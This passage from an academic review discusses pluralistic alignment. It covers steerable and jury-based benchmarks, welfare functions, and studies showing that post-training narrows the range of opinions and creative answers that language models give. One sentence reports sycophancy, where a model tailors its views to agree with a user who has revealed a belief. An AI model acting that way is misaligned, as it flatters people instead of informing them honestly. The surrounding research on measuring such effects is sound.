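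A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between such priorities on request. The tester steers the model towards each priority in turn, scores it by that priority and adds up the results. A model that always scores 0.7 on both helpfulness and harmlessness would get 1.4, while one that scores 0.9 on whichever the tester asks for would get 1.8. A model that does well on the benchmark may still not handle priorities that the benchmark left out.

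Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no existing benchmark of steerability, so they adapted two public datasets for *Steerable Pluralism*. One contains moral questions with several possible replies, each scored between 0 and 1 on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The model receives a target profile, such as high care and low authority, and has to pick the reply that fits it best. Their method did better than Kaleido at this task.

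However, their scoring method brings back the problem that pluralistic alignment is supposed to solve. Three crowdworkers had annotated each reply. If one annotation implies that a reply supports care, another that it goes against care, and the third has nothing to do with care, the total is zero and the reply gets 0.5, the same score as a reply that nobody connected with care. This is the same confusion as in Jiang's example of the lie and the blue shirt. Adams and colleagues say that letting conflicting annotations cancel out makes the scores more faithful, which is reasonable if the conflicts are mistakes but not if the annotators really disagree.

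### How a jury's scores become a decision

A jury-pluralistic benchmark models how much each member of a chosen jury would like an answer, then uses a welfare function to combine their utilities. Sorensen and colleagues mention Twitter's Community Notes as a related system, because it relies on agreement between users who often disagree.

They give a family of welfare functions with one adjustable parameter, α, which sets how much inequality matters:

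w = ((1/n) × Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of jurors and jᵢ is the utility of juror i. When α is 0, the formula gives the plain average. It is undefined when α is 1, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n utilities, replaces it. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off juror.

Suppose two of three jurors love the first answer and the third hates it, while all three find the second answer acceptable.

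| Welfare function | First answer (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Second answer (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (α = 0) | 0.63 | 0.60 | First |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.43 | 0.60 | Second |
| Worst-off juror (α = ∞) | 0.10 | 0.60 | Second |

The preference switches when α is about 0.21, so even a mild dislike of inequality changes the outcome, though the jurors' opinions stay the same. Averaging preferences, as RLHF is meant to do, is therefore a choice about how much the unhappy juror matters.

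The jury approach needs a lot of data about each juror, though grouping similar people could reduce the amount. It also assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same thing for everyone. If the third juror gives low scores to everything, the worst-off rule will give that person too much influence. The plain average can also give one juror too much influence if the scale has no limits, because one juror who reports −10 can outweigh two who report 0.9.

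### Can values be traded off at all?

Some philosophers would reject the calculation itself because they think values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them all. Lecture slides from the Values Lab give the example of a decision involving justice, truth, beauty and efficiency. Calculating an answer would require a "supervalue" into which all four translate.

In a weighted sum of honesty and friendship, some amount of friendship exactly makes up for a given loss of honesty. Someone who believes the two values are incommensurable denies that such an exchange rate exists. A common argument for this view starts from a hard choice in which neither option seems better. If the two options were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one should make it the better choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the options weren't equal on a shared scale.

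Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable. They say the jury approach also assumes commensurability. A multi-objective benchmark is easier to defend because it can show that one model beats another on every objective without anyone deciding how much harmlessness a unit of helpfulness is worth. The objection applies once someone combines the scores.

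This is an important concession for a project that appeals to value pluralism, but it doesn't defeat the project. Pluralists who reject all weighing still have to make choices, and a developer could treat the weights as a record of what a user chose, not as a measurement of what the values are worth. *VALUEFLOW* partly takes this approach. It adopts the roadmap's definition of steerable pluralism and adds intensity, so a user can ask for each value at a different strength. The system can follow that request without converting one value into another, although a response that has to express two values may still favour one.

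### Who makes the choices?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) that every pluralistic method depends on two levels of choices made before any calculation. First-order choices determine what counts as a value and how to measure it. Second-order choices determine who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process. In an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said that developers tend to make the first-order choices based on implicit assumptions, with little justification for choosing one approach over another.

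Whoever designed the phone survey made several such choices by asking adults and not pupils, offering three answers, and counting opinions without asking for reasons. A model could reproduce the 60/30/10 split perfectly and still reflect all of those choices. Kasirzadeh calls the worst case "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial display of pluralism hides a basically monist approach. As a remedy, she proposes a "value card" that would help people track how pluralistic a system is at both levels.

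Sorensen and colleagues say they do not aim to settle "exactly to whom or what to align". They want researchers to justify their design decisions, and they call for more work on who should sit on a jury. Their position is closer to Kasirzadeh's than it might seem. The roadmap's definitions explicitly refer to a population, a set of permitted perspectives and a jury, which makes it easier to see that someone has to choose them. But Kasirzadeh is right that a developer can't avoid these choices, and the roadmap gives little guidance on who is entitled to make them. Some choices are also built into the definitions, such as letting popular support make an answer reasonable.

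Kasirzadeh's demand is hard to satisfy completely, because someone must also choose the process for deciding who has authority. This difficulty is a reason to make the choices public and open to challenge rather than ignore them.

Wu and Bodhwani later reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics, using the roadmap's three definitions. They also asked whose preferences each work used as its standard, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. Only 29 works specified both a kind of pluralism and a standard based on real people at one of these levels. Some of the others had different aims, so the omission is not necessarily a fault. Of the 29, only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those four tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or group.

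## Whether post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also propose that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism when the population to match is internet users. If they are right, a pretrained model may reproduce the spread of people's opinions better than the chatbot developers make from it.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" starts its argument with what each stage of training rewards. In pretraining, a model scores best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation occurs in the training text. If 60% of the people who write about a school phone ban say yes, 30% say no and 10% say it depends, the best prediction is 60/30/10. Preference training doesn't reward matching those proportions. Suppose a reward model gives "yes" a score of 0.7, "no" 0.6 and "it depends" 0.5. A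 chatbot that keeps the 60/30/10 split averages 0.65, while one that always says yes gets 0.7. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the pretrained model, which preserves some variety, but the reward favours a single answer.

### The 2024 experiment

To test the hypothesis, Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GlobalOpinionQA collects questions from cross-national opinion surveys, and the team used 741 that both Americans and Japanese people had answered. The Machine Personality Inventory has 120 statements, such as "Make friends easily", and people rate how well each one describes them. For each question, the team averaged the probability a model gave to each answer over five prompts, then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers, where zero means a perfect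 match.

| Models (pretrained → post-trained) | Post-training | US opinion | Japanese opinion | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | Instruction tuning | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | Instruction tuning | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B → Chat | RLHF | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B → Chat | RLHF | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
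| Gemma 7B → IT | Instruction tuning, RLHF | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5-turbo | Unknown | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Counting a further comparison with German opinion, the distance rose in 23 of 24 cases, with GPT-3 on personality the only exception. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about comparing davinci-002 with GPT-3.5-turbo because they could not confirm that the earlier model was the basis for the later one.

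"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" describes Alpaca and Tulu as RLHF models in the caption of its results table, but its appendix lists only instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers. Instruction tuning is still a form of text prediction, so the argument about rewards can't explain why Tulu moved almost as far from American opinion as LLaMA 2 13B did. A more likely reason is that the examples usually show one good answer to each instruction. The experiment supports the claim that post-training can narrow a model's answers, but it doesn't show that RLHF in particular is responsible.

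### What Jensen-Shannon distance can and can't show

To compare a human distribution P with a model's distribution Q, the measure first averages them into a third distribution, M. It then calculates how far each is from M:

D(P, Q) = √(½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ))

Here pᵢ, qᵢ and mᵢ are the probabilities of answer i, and a term with zero probability counts as zero. With logarithms to base 2, the distance ranges from 0 to 1.

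Suppose the human split is 60/30/10. A model that answers 95/5/0 has the three options in the right order but is much too confident in the first, and its distance is 0.39. A model that guesses uniformly has no information about the town at all, yet its distance is only 0.28. A lower score can therefore reflect ignorance. (The roadmap doesn't specify its logarithm base, so these numbers are comparable with each other but not with the table.)

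This concern applies to the GlobalOpinionQA results, because every pretrained model spread its answers on those questions more evenly than people did. Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. Post-training took LLaMA 2 13B from too spread out, at 1.19, to too concentrated, at 0.51. On the personality test, people's answers had an entropy of 1.23, and only some of the pretrained models were more spread out than that. GPT-3's answers were much more concentrated, with an entropy of 0.82. Post-training raised this to 0.90, the only case where it increased the entropy and also the only case where it reduced the distance from people's answers.

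To test the role of entropy, Sorensen and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, so that 95/5/0 might become 5/0/95. This keeps the entropy the same but removes any information about which answers are popular. The distances generally increased, which suggests that the models had captured something about human opinion. But for LLaMA 2 13B on US opinion, shuffling raised the pretrained model's distance from 0.37 to 0.51 and the chat model's from 0.53 to 0.67, so the gap between them stayed at 0.16.

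On this evidence, post-training concentrated the chat model's answers without making it worse at identifying the ones Americans favour. This still reduces distributional pluralism, since a chatbot with a 95/5/0 split would tell nearly everyone in the town the same thing. This doesn't mean the pretrained model represented Americans well. Sorensen and colleagues leave the role of entropy for further research and call their findings an initial indication.

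### Several views in one longer answer

A multiple-choice question makes a model pick one option, so it can't show whether a chatbot would present several views together. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-trained models largely do this. They asked pretrained Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums, and sampled five answers to each.

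The chat model's answers were more alike than the pretrained model's. On the disputed topics, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers to the same question was 0.36 for the chat model, up from 0.17 for the pretrained model, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times longer. When GPT-4 sorted the answers by stance, most of the pretrained model's were either yes or no, while most of the chat model's presented both sides. In the roadmap's terms, the chat model showed less distributional pluralism than the pretrained model but more Overton pluralism.

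Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model's answers had lost information. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each of the pretrained model's answers was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. Answers with a lot of missing content tended to be unhelpful, so they conclude that variety drops mostly because the chat model leaves out low-quality content and gathers information into one answer.

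They also found that a pretrained model could imitate the chat model if its prompt included example answers and a summary of the answer to imitate. On the open-ended questions, the closest of the pretrained model's five attempts was nearly as similar to the chat model's answer (0.33) as the chat model's answers were to each other (0.34). Post-training seems mainly to select from behaviour the pretrained model was already capable of.

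This study gives good reason not to treat similar answers as proof of lost perspectives, but it is less convincing as evidence that nothing important was lost. GPT-4, itself a post-trained model, judged both what was helpful and what was missing, and it may have marked down a minority view that the pretrained model expressed badly. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives that the judge may not recognise. They also warn that a model can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including ones nobody supports. For example, one of the disputed questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and presenting both sides may not improve the answer. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

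### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people who hold a view rate how well an answer represents it, which avoids the problem of an automated judge. A model whose answers each covered exactly one viewpoint would score 17%. The eight post-trained models averaged 39%, so they typically represented more than one group. This is consistent with Lake and colleagues' account.

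The models look worse when the results are weighted by popularity. They averaged 0.48, while covering only the largest group on each question would score 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that score. The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer expresses it.

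They also compared coverage with an earlier study of political slant. Among the seven models in both studies, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. A plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

Repeating such a large survey for every new model would be expensive, so the team also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from human ratings, which makes the predictions useful for early comparisons. The benchmark shows that current chatbots have low coverage, but it included no models that had only been pretrained, so it can't show whether post-training raised or lowered that coverage.

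Coverage can also shrink during a conversation, after a user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* attributes this drop to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A survey-style test would not detect it, because the model gets no information about the person asking.

### Repetition in creative answers

Jiang's best-known work on narrowing, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about a different kind of variety. The researchers collected 26,000 real chatbot queries with many acceptable answers, about 58% of which asked for creative content. The paper won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school.

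The team sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 queries. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

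These findings don't confirm the roadmap's hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues did not set out to compare models before and after post-training, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment or something else. Creative variety is also separate from variety of opinion. A chatbot that always compares time to a river could still split its answers 60/30/10 on phone bans.

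In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then checked how well reward models predicted the average rating. The predictions were worse for answers that people disagreed about, and for answers of similar quality. Some of the drop for answers of similar quality is expected, because correlations weaken when items differ little. Still, a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers much higher would push a chatbot towards that answer.

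Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much the similarity scores prove. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with answers to unrelated queries, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. They used the original models' answers to build a stricter comparison, pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same query, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison implied.

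Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the time example, where Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the 43 original models they could re-examine, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. This undermines the description of two clusters, but the answers are no less concentrated.

The bigger gap is that nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. Time as a river is a very old metaphor, and a crowd of human writers might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses.

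The two papers also differ on the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder than the version they quote. It describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale, and presents changes to training as one part of the solution, alongside changes to how people use a model.

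### Training a model to keep its range

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), including Jiang, tested opinions and variety in the same models. They compared the pretrained and standard post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a third version of each with their own method.

Spectrum Tuning starts from the pretrained model and trains it on data from more than 40 sources, including surveys, personal preferences and random draws. A training example might describe a survey and then list one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over what different people might say. By the tenth, it can use the earlier answers to adjust its predictions to this person. This training therefore encourages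 both distributional and steerable pluralism.

The team measured how well each version matched human answers on data sources it had not been trained on. The table shows the results for GlobalOpinionQA. These are Jensen-Shannon divergences, which are squared distances, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2024 figures.

| Model family | Pretrained | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
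|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Standard post-training gave a worse match than the pretrained model in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets and three model families. The exception was Llama on a test about random draws from an urn, which doesn't involve opinion. Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. These results support the roadmap's hypothesis more strongly than the original experiment did, and they come from newer models.

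A second test addresses the worry that pretrained models score well only because they are vague. Sorensen and colleagues gave the models some examples, such as a person's earlier answers, and checked whether their top choice for the next example was correct. Spreading probability more evenly doesn't help, because only the top choice counts. Standard post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary knowledge and ability tests, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two. So post-training seems to reduce steerability as well as spread, though the losses are often small. In predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before post-training, 40.4% after standard post-training, and 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning.

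The team measured variety on 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. Given only a description of the task, standard post-trained Gemma produced about six different valid answers in 100 attempts, because it kept repeating itself. The pretrained version was more varied, but fewer than a fifth of its answers were valid. With Spectrum Tuning, Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers.

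The benefits were less consistent on chatbot prompts. People judged Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended prompts. On one set, Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct usable answers than either other version. On the other, it did no better than the pretrained model, partly because its answers often didn't meet the length requirements. It also generally did worse than standard post-training on tests with a single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that making the best chatbot and keeping a wide range of answers may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. For now, Spectrum Tuning looks more useful for simulating a population or generating ideas than for replacing a general assistant.

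### Keeping raters' disagreements in the data

Developers could also keep the same training method but change how they combine people's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants judged models' answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The team trained models on these ratings and compared five ways of handling disagreement: keeping every rating, averaging them, taking the majority vote, picking one at random, and using only cases where everyone agreed.

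Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and nearly six times as much as requiring full agreement did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

However, averaging did almost as well, lowering the toxicity score by 0.229, compared with 0.242 for keeping every rating. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" criticizes averaging, so the 53% figure does little to support its criticism. An average still changes when a minority of raters finds an answer toxic, whereas the result of a majority vote does not. Requiring full agreement also discards every contested answer, which leaves less data to learn from.

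Reducing toxicity is a different goal from widening the range of views a model gives, since a model could become less toxic by avoiding contested subjects altogether. Measured toxicity also depends on whose ratings a developer uses. Men in the study rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did.
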